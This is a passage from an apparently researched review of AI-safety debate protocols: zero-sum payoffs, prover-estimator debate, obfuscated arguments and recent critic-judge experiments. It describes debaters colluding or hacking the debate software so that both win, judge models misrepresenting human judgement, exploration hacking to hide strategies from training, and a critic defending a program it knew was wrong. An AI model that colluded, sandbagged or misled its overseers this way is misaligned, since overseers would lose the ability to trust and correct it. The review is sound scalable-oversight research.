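*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that competition produces uninformative messages, and lists fake evidence, overconfident claims and near-verbatim copying among the failures in debate transcripts. It proposes instead that both debaters share the aim of maximising the information their messages add about the right answer. Debaters who really had that aim could not collude harmfully. But rewarding it in training would require knowing the right answers, and debate is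 meant for cases where nobody does. If the reward uses the judge's confidence in place of the truth, the debaters maximise it by convincing the judge together. Kovařík accepts that penalising both sides for confusing the judge may suit other uses of argument, but he objects to it when a person relies on the debate to verify that an AI's answer is safe.

### What the payoff does not control

The zero-sum argument is about rewards, but a trained model may pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. One commenter on Kovařík's post imagined two AIs that each want a high voltage in a wire in their own circuits. The judge normally sends one volt to the winner. The AIs could together persuade the judge to pull out both wires and attach them to a high-voltage power source, which would give both what they want even though only one can win the debate. Kovařík replied that any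 advanced AI poses this problem, with or without debate, and that designers should not count on the opposing debater to solve it.

Irving and colleagues described a similar case, in which a debater hacks the software that runs the debate so that both players win forever. The other debater could win the current game by reporting the attempt, but it would have little reason to if it believed the hack would work.

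Even players with exactly opposite aims can cooperate if they hold different beliefs. In Kovařík's example, a person thinks something is chocolate and their enemy thinks it is poison, so both want the person to eat it. He expects such cooperation to be rare between copies of one model, since copies start out with the same beliefs. But copies also tend to overlook the same errors, and no payoff rule corrects that.

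### What a safety case would have to show about training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues to train it while it works. The argument needs four claims:

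- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- An agent that is good at the game gives mostly correct answers.
- Its error rate does not grow much during use.
- The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

Most of the assumptions about training fall under the first claim. The zero-sum argument applies to players who have already found their best strategies, and real training might not get close to that. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could raise its average reward much by switching to any other policy. Models that play this well must exist within a realistic computing budget, training must converge, and it must converge to the global equilibrium rather than a worse stable point.

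Buhl and colleagues' main worry about the last step is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A critic might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide. The payoff rule discourages this, because the critic loses reward by holding back, but the rule cannot correct a behaviour that never appears in training. One proposed check is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would take that as evidence that the proposer was not exploration hacking. A sharp fall would suggest that the critic had been missing wins. However, a critic could also hold back during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

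The claim about correct answers depends on the judge. People cannot judge every debate, so the plan uses a model that imitates human judges. Random errors in its rulings should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. The judge model might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. A zero-sum payoff would not prevent this, because it only sets the proposer against the critic. Buhl and colleagues suggest tests to show that the judge model cannot deceive in this way, but leave open whether these would work for a very capable judge. The claim also requires a protocol in which a proposer cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either player to find.

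The remaining claims restrict where the company can use the agent. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error the agent still makes is as harmful as it could be, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make before the company resets its data centre. For example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1% would make about ten errors, which is acceptable only if sabotage takes considerably more than ten. The argument fails if a single error could be catastrophic.

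Buhl and colleagues say that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

### The price: a critic that objects to right answers too

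The rule rewards the critic for every ruling against the proposer, whether or not the ruling is correct. Suppose a program is correct, and the judge would accept it with probability 0.95 if the critic agreed. A weak objection that lowers this to 0.85 triples the critic's reward, from 0.05 to 0.15. A critic that learns this will object to everything. Its J is then zero, so only the reasons it gives can help the judge. Kovařík notes that some things look like flaws but are not, which gives the critic too large an advantage, and he suggests letting the two players answer each other's claims.

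A critic has a motive to hold back only if a bad objection can lower its reward. Irving and colleagues compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight because only winning counts. A critic facing a right answer is in this position from the start. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in a right answer. A wild accusation has a 10% chance of cutting that confidence to 10%, but otherwise the judge sees through it and becomes 95% confident. If the judge only names the more likely winner, the accusation raises the critic's chance of winning from zero to 10%. If the critic's reward is instead one minus the judge's confidence, staying silent gives it a higher reward (0.2) than making the accusation does on average (0.135).

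Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores for this reason, though these require more information from the judge. They also suggested telling the judge to penalise misleading statements that the other player exposes. Both remedies work only to the extent that the judge can recognise a bad objection with the proposer's help.

### Early experiments

In most of the early experiments, the researchers assigned each debater a side, so the critic had no choice about which to argue. This makes the experiments a fair test of whether reasons alone can help a judge. The first, by Irving and colleagues, used no language. The judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. An honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but could not lie about them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of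 the time when the players chose them and the liar had to name its false digit before play began. If the liar could change its story during the game, accuracy was only 74.4%.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the hidden image with a hidden passage. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and debated a question about it, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation that appeared in the text. After three rounds, the judge picked an answer.

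Language-model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after hearing a single consultant and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. Each question had two possible answers, so the language models' J was 0.52 after a debate and 0.08 after consultancy. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a second model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer.

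Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. So these debaters were still far from the optimal play that the theory assumes. The judge also relied on the quotation tool for much of the checking. Khan and colleagues expect that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They add that earlier training had inclined the models towards honesty, and that the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text.

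*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether the result holds when the judge is less capable, rather than less informed, than the debaters. Researchers at Google DeepMind used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, logic and images, and four judge models of different strengths. Debate between assigned sides beat consultancy on every set. Compared with judges answering alone, debate improved accuracy on hidden-passage questions for every judge except the weakest. On text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, it helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made the weakest and strongest judges less accurate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments gave it little new information.

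The DeepMind researchers also examined "open debate", which is closer to the setup with a proposer and a critic. One debater defends the answer the model would have chosen, and the other has to oppose it. The researchers sorted their existing debates by whether a debater's assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The opponent objected to right and wrong answers alike. Even so, judges rejected wrong answers much more often than in open consultancy, where the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices. They also rejected somewhat more right answers. On hidden-passage questions this lowered overall accuracy, because the model had chosen correctly 88% of the time and a judge who always accepted its choice did well. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

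Unlike these two experiments with language models, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the debaters on the judge's rulings. It used an 8-billion-parameter model, again on hidden-passage questions. At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued to the end from each one. A judge model assigned a confidence level to each side, and training made the debater more likely to write the kind of speech that had earned more confidence. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on past human rulings because the original accepted a lone consultant's answer 72% of the time, when the correct rate was 50%.

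The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward accuracy. Training a consultant the same way made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate. The debater used 96% more quoted words in its speeches after training, while the consultant mostly repeated quotations it had already used. The debater's new skills also carried over better than the consultant's to an untrained judge, GPT-4o. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, which suggests the consultant had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

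These gains may owe little to criticism. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for a single consultant. The judge was also as accurate on one-turn debates, which left no room for a reply, as on two-turn debates. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from hearing a case for each answer, rather than from one model finding faults in what the other said. A critic that offers no answer of its own can help the judge only by finding faults. Training experiments in 2026 tested such critics more directly. In those by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer can also reply to the critic before the judge rules.

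## A critic that must state probabilities: prover-estimator debate

A critic can detect that an answer is wrong without being able to locate the mistake. A proposer can exploit this by splitting a wrong answer into so many steps that the critic has no realistic chance of finding the flawed one. The critic can then only object that there is a mistake somewhere, and a critic that always objects would give the judge the same objection to a correct answer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Prover-estimator debate addresses it by making the critic state probabilities and lowering its reward when they are wrong.

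### Mistakes that nobody can find

Obfuscated arguments emerged as a problem in debate experiments that began at OpenAI. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers changed the rules several times to stop debaters from being evasive or ambiguous, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can pick some number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that. The dishonest debater can also say that some step in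 the proof that the test works must be wrong, though it can't tell which. They doubt that this example would fool a judge, since checking the proof is so much easier than factoring. They saw no such difference with the physics arguments.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. It picks an honest-sounding claim to support the answer it has to defend. The claim should be one that is probably true if the answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats this until it is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false claims to support almost any conclusion.

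Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano show two honest physics arguments, each of which had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over a single final step was between near certainty and 96%, so a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, though the judge needs to examine only a few of them. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer was short.

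### How the critic's estimates earn or lose reward

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the argument short by exploring only one branch of it. The proposer is called the prover and the critic the estimator. The first version appeared in 2025, and a revision of July 2026 corrected an error in its main theorem. Under the revised rules, the stakes rise as the debate gets closer to the judge. They depend on a number r below 1 and on d, the number of times the proposer splits a claim:

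1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic states a probability that the claim under debate is true. The proposer earns, on average, r^(d+1) times the probability that the critic gave to its answer.
2. The proposer calls the critic's estimate too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. With three subclaims there are eight combinations.
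4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, and an agreed rule works out whether the main claim would then be true. If the result is on average higher than the critic's earlier estimate, the critic has contradicted itself. A proposer that called the estimate too low gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round, and one that called it too high loses the same amount.
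5. The proposer picks one subclaim to pursue. If splits remain, the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the end, the proposer again calls the critic's estimate too low, too high or about right, and the judge rules on the remaining claim. The proposer gains or loses the gap between the ruling, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimate. A fresh copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so the proposer cannot tailor it to the dispute.

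The critic's reward is always the proposer's with the sign reversed. Calling an estimate "about right" earns and costs nothing.

Suppose the claim is that a new version of a sorting program is faster than the old one. Everyone agrees that "faster" means winning on at least two of three kinds of input: short lists, long lists and nearly sorted lists. The proposer splits the claim once, with one subclaim for each kind of input, and the judge can settle any subclaim by timing both versions. If r is 2/3, a value explained below, the stakes are 4/9 for the opening answer, 2/3 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's ruling.

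If the new version is faster on all three kinds, an accurate critic gives probability 1 to the claim and to every subclaim. The proposer then earns only the 0.44 for its answer, because every estimate is correct. A pessimistic critic might instead give the claim a probability of 0.1, and say that there is a 10% chance that all three subclaims hold and a 90% chance that none does. These estimates are consistent, so the second stake yields nothing on average. The proposer earns only 0.04 for its answer, but it then says that the estimate for long lists is too low. The judge times the programs, and the proposer earns another 0.90. By being pessimistic, the critic loses 0.40 less on the answer but 0.90 more on the estimate for long lists.

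An optimistic critic that gives every claim a probability of 0.9 loses most when the answer is wrong. If the new version is slower on all three kinds of list and the proposer says it is faster, the critic loses 0.40 for believing the answer. The proposer then says the estimate for long lists is too high and gains another 0.9.

| Critic | Cost when the proposer's answer is right | Cost when the proposer's answer is wrong |
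|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.44 | 0 |
| Gives every claim 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Gives every claim 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

These figures assume that the proposer knows which estimates are wrong. In either case, both biased critics lose more than the accurate one. But under the plain zero-sum payoff, a critic facing a correct answer could gain by raising a weak objection.

The critic could try to object to the conclusion without committing itself on any subclaim. If it gives the true claim a probability of 0.1 but concedes all three subclaims, the consistency check adds a penalty of 0.6, for a total of 0.64. It could also spread its doubt evenly. Suppose it gives the claim a probability of zero and says that exactly two of the three subclaims are false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim then has a probability of 1/3. These probabilities are consistent, but the proposer can pick any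 subclaim and scores 2/3 when the judge confirms it. The critic's penalty for agreeing would have been only 0.44.

Spreading doubt across the steps also protects an honest critic from an obfuscated argument. Suppose the conclusion now needs all three steps to hold, exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. The critic gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 2/3. Whichever step the proposer picks is true two times in three. If the proposer calls the estimate too low, it gains 1/3 when the step is true and loses 2/3 when it is false. The proposer therefore gains nothing on average by defending the wrong answer, even though the critic never finds the false step.

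### Why some correct arguments still lose

The critic can make the same statement about a correct argument. If all three steps are true and the critic insists that one is false, the proposer earns 1/3 from the judge's ruling. The critic would have lost 4/9 by agreeing, so it gains by objecting falsely. Lowering r to 1/3 restores the incentive to agree, because the critic then loses only 1/9 by agreeing. But for an argument with 100 steps that must all hold, r has to be 1/100. A right answer then earns 0.0001 and a wrong one zero, and training has to detect that difference among individual rewards and losses that can be close to 1.

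*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures this fragility with a number ρ. Suppose random, possibly correlated errors corrupt the true answers to the subclaims, so that each is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two of three true subclaims are enough, two errors must occur together to change the conclusion, and ρ is 1.5. An error rate of 10% on each subclaim can then overturn the conclusion at most 15% of the time. If all three must hold, any one error is enough and ρ is 3. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ, which gives the 2/3 in the sorting example.

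The difference grows with each split. With ten splits of three subclaims each, training needs about 1.5¹⁰, or 58, debates to get a useful signal if ρ is 1.5. If ρ is 3, it needs about 59,000, which is no better than choosing branches at random. The protocol therefore gives no advantage for arguments in which every step must hold, such as mathematical proofs. The paper suggests handling those with proof-checking software and reserving this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

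The post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduced the first version of the protocol. In the comments, Barnes praised the mathematics but wrote that the protocol does not solve the examples she had started from. In her view, a judge could clearly stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was to accept the honest arguments that look the same. She also thinks it plausible that such arguments are rare in practice. Irving agreed and added that most later experiments on overseeing AI had been too weak to detect the problem.

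Finding stable arguments may be hard. The 2025 version showed that they exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, but Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell that they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* discusses the same concern. For example, three benchmarks run on one faulty computer could all be wrong for the same reason.

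### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem covers honest and dishonest proposers separately. An honest proposer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does, if on almost all questions it can answer the question and every subclaim correctly and can find a ρ-stable way to split the claims. In the sorting example, this minimum is 4/9, which is what the proposer earned against the accurate critic.

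The dishonest part does not need stable arguments or subclaims that anyone can answer. For every proposer there is a critic that holds the proposer's average reward to

(share of right answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as one likes. A smaller η requires a critic with more computing power, which grows in proportion to 1/η². The bound on that computing power also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a split, because the critic has to consider every combination. Splits therefore have to stay small.

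The proof constructs this critic by looking for bets that the proposer could win on average and adjusting the probabilities until none remain. The critic doesn't need the true answer to each subclaim, only estimates that the proposer cannot distinguish from the truth. But the adjustment procedure uses the true answers, which would take an impractical amount of computation to obtain. The proof therefore shows that a modest critic of this kind exists, without giving a practical way to train one.

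Together, the two parts imply that the proposer answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where it commits to a strategy first and the critic responds as well as it can. The proposer has to go first because the proof builds the critic to fit a particular proposer. For training, the paper recommends updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against a critic that has adapted to it.

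The conditions become strict in deep debates. In the sorting example, an error rate below 5% is guaranteed only if the proposer lacks correct answers on at most 0.44% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most another 0.44%. With ten splits and the same ρ, each limit falls to about one question in 8,650.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so a judge cannot rely on the result of a single debate, which may reward a wrong answer. Li and colleagues remove this limitation in a protocol published in October 2026. Their critic can either win the debate by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or dispute a subclaim picked at random, with weights calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the proposer says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. If the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 do not support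 it, and a random pick will find one of these about a quarter of the time. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, one error would overturn it, and the critic can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Following these rules is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The critic disputes right and wrong answers alike, so its J is zero by design. This is harmless because an honest proposer can defend any subclaim the critic picks, and the information comes from the judge's ruling on that subclaim. One debate may easily miss the error, so debates must be repeated. Li and colleagues prove that the number of checks needed grows as ρ^d, and that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

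### Where collusion remains possible

The honest part of the theorem holds against every critic, so one that always objects cannot push an honest proposer's average reward below the guaranteed amount. The dishonest part guarantees only that a good critic exists, so it offers no protection if the actual critic habitually agrees with wrong answers or colludes with the proposer.

The payoffs discourage such agreement. In the sorting example, a critic that endorses the wrong answer loses 1.30, while an accurate one loses nothing. But as in any zero-sum debate, the payoffs cannot correct a critic that never tries the better strategy in training. Debaters might also hide information in the subclaims, which the paper lists as an open problem.

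This complicates one practical benefit the paper describes, that developers could use the proposer's average reward to tell whether training had worked. The inference is valid if the critic is playing close to its best, but otherwise a high reward may mean only that the critic is bad. In the sorting example, the proposer earns more when its answer is wrong and the critic is optimistic than when its answer is right and the critic is accurate.

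Shared mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the new program is not faster, but both models conclude that it is. The critic gives the claim a probability of 1, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.44, the same as for a right answer. If the proposer labels every later estimate as about right, the judge's final ruling changes neither model's reward, so neither gets any sign of the mistake. The equilibrium result rules this case out by assuming that the proposer can find the right answer on nearly every question.

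The critic has to know what the proposer knows. In the comments on the 2025 post, Irving explained that this assumption is reasonable if the two are copies of one model or very similar. Such models are also the most likely to share blind spots. Using a different model as critic might reduce shared mistakes, but a stronger proposer could then make arguments that it can navigate and the critic cannot.

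The theorem also assumes the judge's rulings are correct. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, imagined judges who find every claim with a negative tone improbable. The proposer writes the subclaims, so it could word them to exploit this bias. Irving replied that systematic human bias is a big issue and can defeat the method before the debate rules come into play.

### A first experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the 2025 version of the game, using questions about long passages. Both players began as copies of the same model, and stronger commercial models stood in for the human judge. They updated the critic after every batch of debates and the proposer after every fifth batch, in line with the theoretical advice to let the critic catch up.

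Neither player clearly learned its role. The smallest critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities fluctuated throughout. The proposer remained almost identical to the model it started from, and its average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the critic gave all of them a probability near 0.5 even though it could read the passage. Probabilities like these give the judge no more information than random objections would.

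Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. They call the problem structural and not just a matter of scale, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models were small, the training was short, and the stand-in judge's rulings were noisy. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou also trained the critic to match the stand-in judge's rulings on subclaims instead of training it on the protocol's payoff. This should have been easier, but the critic still did not improve reliably.

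They do not think the result refutes the theory. They did not test obfuscation itself, and their debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws. They suggest training the critic on a fixed set of well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the proposer against it.

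## A critic free to agree or object

The plain zero-sum payoff gives the critic a reason to attack right answers. Prover-estimator debate removes that reason, but the first attempt to train models to play it failed. A simpler option is to let the critic choose its stance. In the open debates that Google DeepMind studied in 2024, the opponent had to object to every answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal dropped that requirement in May 2026 and let the critic agree when it found nothing wrong. The judge can then learn something from the critic's stance, provided the critic is good at spotting errors and has no motive to hide them.

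### How the experiments worked

In each debate Elasky and colleagues ran, the proposer wrote an answer, then the critic worked through it and declared whether it agreed, giving its reasons. Both models then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither could change its position. Finally, a weaker judge ruled the answer right or wrong.

They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer it chose unopposed. In one shorter version, the judge saw only the answer, and in another, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening stance.

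The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell must be correct. The judge saw the whole task, so the critic could not help by quoting text hidden from the judge, as the debaters did in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

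One model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved alone and the gain in the judge's macro-F1 from consultancy to debate.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debaters' model alone | Judge's model alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
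| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two results are compatible with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points.

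### Fewer wrong answers accepted

In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen models, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0% of all answers under consultancy to 8.7% under debate. They fell from 18.3% to 8.3% with Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus. The judge did not wrongly reject a larger share of answers in any of the three.

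The published tables show that Opus 4.5 rejected some answers under consultancy, was right about 70% of the time and had a macro-F1 of 0.615. This conflicts with the researchers' own comment that it accepted every answer. The tables are probably more reliable, and they still show that the judge agreed too readily.

Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening stance. When the judge saw only that stance and the answer, its macro-F1 was about the same as after the full debate, and the two verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. For Opus, the short version cost $0.76 per puzzle, about half the $1.55 for the full debate. These tests measured only the judge's verdicts, so they don't show whether the later speeches would be useful in training.

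In a preliminary test on the programming problems, adding a second consultant that wrote and defended its own answer made no clear difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The benefit of a critic therefore did not come simply from giving the judge more to read. The second consultant added another one-sided case instead of examining the answer in dispute, as a critic does.

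The size of the gain depends on how well the judge does without a critic. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. As a result, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. In one debate, both models correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge claimed that a line would overwrite the last item in a list, even though the line before it prevented this.

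Simpler instructions raised the larger Qwen judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 but hardly changed its score under debate. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3, and Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller gain as the more reliable estimate. When they used the critic's own 122-billion-parameter model as the judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones, and the 1.9-point gain may be due to chance. Debate scored between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four combinations of judge and instructions. The critic added less with a stronger judge because it mainly made up for the judge's weaknesses.

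Simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every version of the test, partly because the judge began to produce verdicts in the wrong format.

### When the judge gains from a critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that a gain requires a critic that is better than the judge on its own at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks what the critic says. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the pairings that did not gain, so being better at checking than producing is not enough.

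The first condition can be tested by calculating Youden's J from the published error counts. The figures below are approximate because the question sets differ slightly between versions.

| Debaters and judge | Critic's hit rate | Critic's false-alarm rate | Critic's J | Judge's J, answer only | Judge's J, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
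| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

In the first three rows, the critic is much better than the judge alone, and debate brings the judge close to the critic's level. In the last two rows, the critic adds nothing. The Opus critic missed half of the wrong answers but still helped because its judge was weak. The gpt-oss critic was about as good as the Opus critic, but its judge was already better than it was.

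The evidence for the second condition is weaker. The researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and label whether the judge had checked the answer itself, for example by tracing the program on an input. When the verdict was right and a critic was present, the judges in the first three rows had done so in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy, 31% under debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. The smallest Qwen judge did so in 67%, 53% and 25% of cases, respectively.

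In one example, a gpt-oss critic objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of tests in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The critic had wrongly said that the program would print 0, but running the program would still have confirmed that it failed.

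No human has checked the labels. The two conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a good critic faces a judge who does not check. The gpt-oss judge did not simply copy its critic, because its J stayed close to 0.54 instead of falling to the critic's 0.42. The researchers describe the first condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

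They suggest auditing a critic before using it. A developer would label a small sample of the intended work, compare the critic with the judge alone, and use debate only if the critic is clearly better.

### Critics that agree too often

None of these critics came close to always objecting, and four of the five objected to at most 5% of right answers. They mainly erred by agreeing too often, endorsing between 22% and 53% of wrong answers.

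In most of these endorsements, the critic seems to have missed the error. In 85% to 100% of the cases reviewed, it had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. On an ARC puzzle, for example, the critic would confirm that the proposer had applied its own rule correctly without testing whether the rule fitted all the examples.

False objections accounted for under 2% of all answers on the puzzles and 3% to 11% on the programming problems. On one programming problem, the critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that reduced a counter. When the proposer pointed this out, the critic repeated the faulty trace. Elasky and colleagues think such objections are more convincing in code because the judge cannot run the program, while an invented rule for a puzzle has to fit several visible examples. They recommend rewarding critics for objections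 that the judge can test and leaving critics free to agree.

### The June update

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added more than 700 competition-level mathematics problems. Debate did significantly better than consultancy in two of three pairings, this time including gpt-oss. But those gains look different when compared with the judge's macro-F1 on the answer alone.

| Debaters and judge, mathematics | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
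|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing a consultant. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed that decline. Only the larger Qwen judge did better with a critic than with the answer alone.

The update also found that the judges' recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the larger Qwen judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the smallest Qwen judge. The researchers concluded that the judges were probably accepting what the critic said without checking it, even though they had been told to check for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the May paper, in which the larger Qwen judge had checked nearly every correct verdict.

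The judges probably relied only partly on the critic. A judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. These judges overruled a mistaken critic about half the time and a correct one much less often, so they must have used some information of their own. Critics also make more mistakes on hard questions, where the judge would do worse even without a critic.

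A caveat to the mathematics results is that a benchmark that marks only the final number can reward bad reasoning. The May paper had left mathematics out of its main results for this reason. In one pilot debate, the final number was right, but the critic had accepted the central step of the argument without checking it.

A faulty answer key can distort the results even more. In a February 2026 experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges who had seen a debate accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers traced this mostly to errors in the benchmark, and a later review flagged problems in 646 of the tasks. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both end dates, but its test expected one day fewer. A critic that endorsed a program following those instructions would be recorded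 as agreeing with a wrong answer.

### What happens if both players can win

Under the instructions for the programming debates, "Both participants can WIN" if the answer was right and the critic agreed. Both would lose if the answer was wrong and the critic missed the error. A critic that objected would lose if the judge accepted the answer. With a perfect judge, these rules would reward honest criticism. But in training without an answer key, an answer counts as right if the judge accepts it, so both models could win by endorsing a wrong answer that the judge fails to catch.

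One published transcript shows a critic defending a program after noticing that it was wrong. The task was to build a tree of n points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. For two points and a total of 2, it would report success even though no such tree exists.

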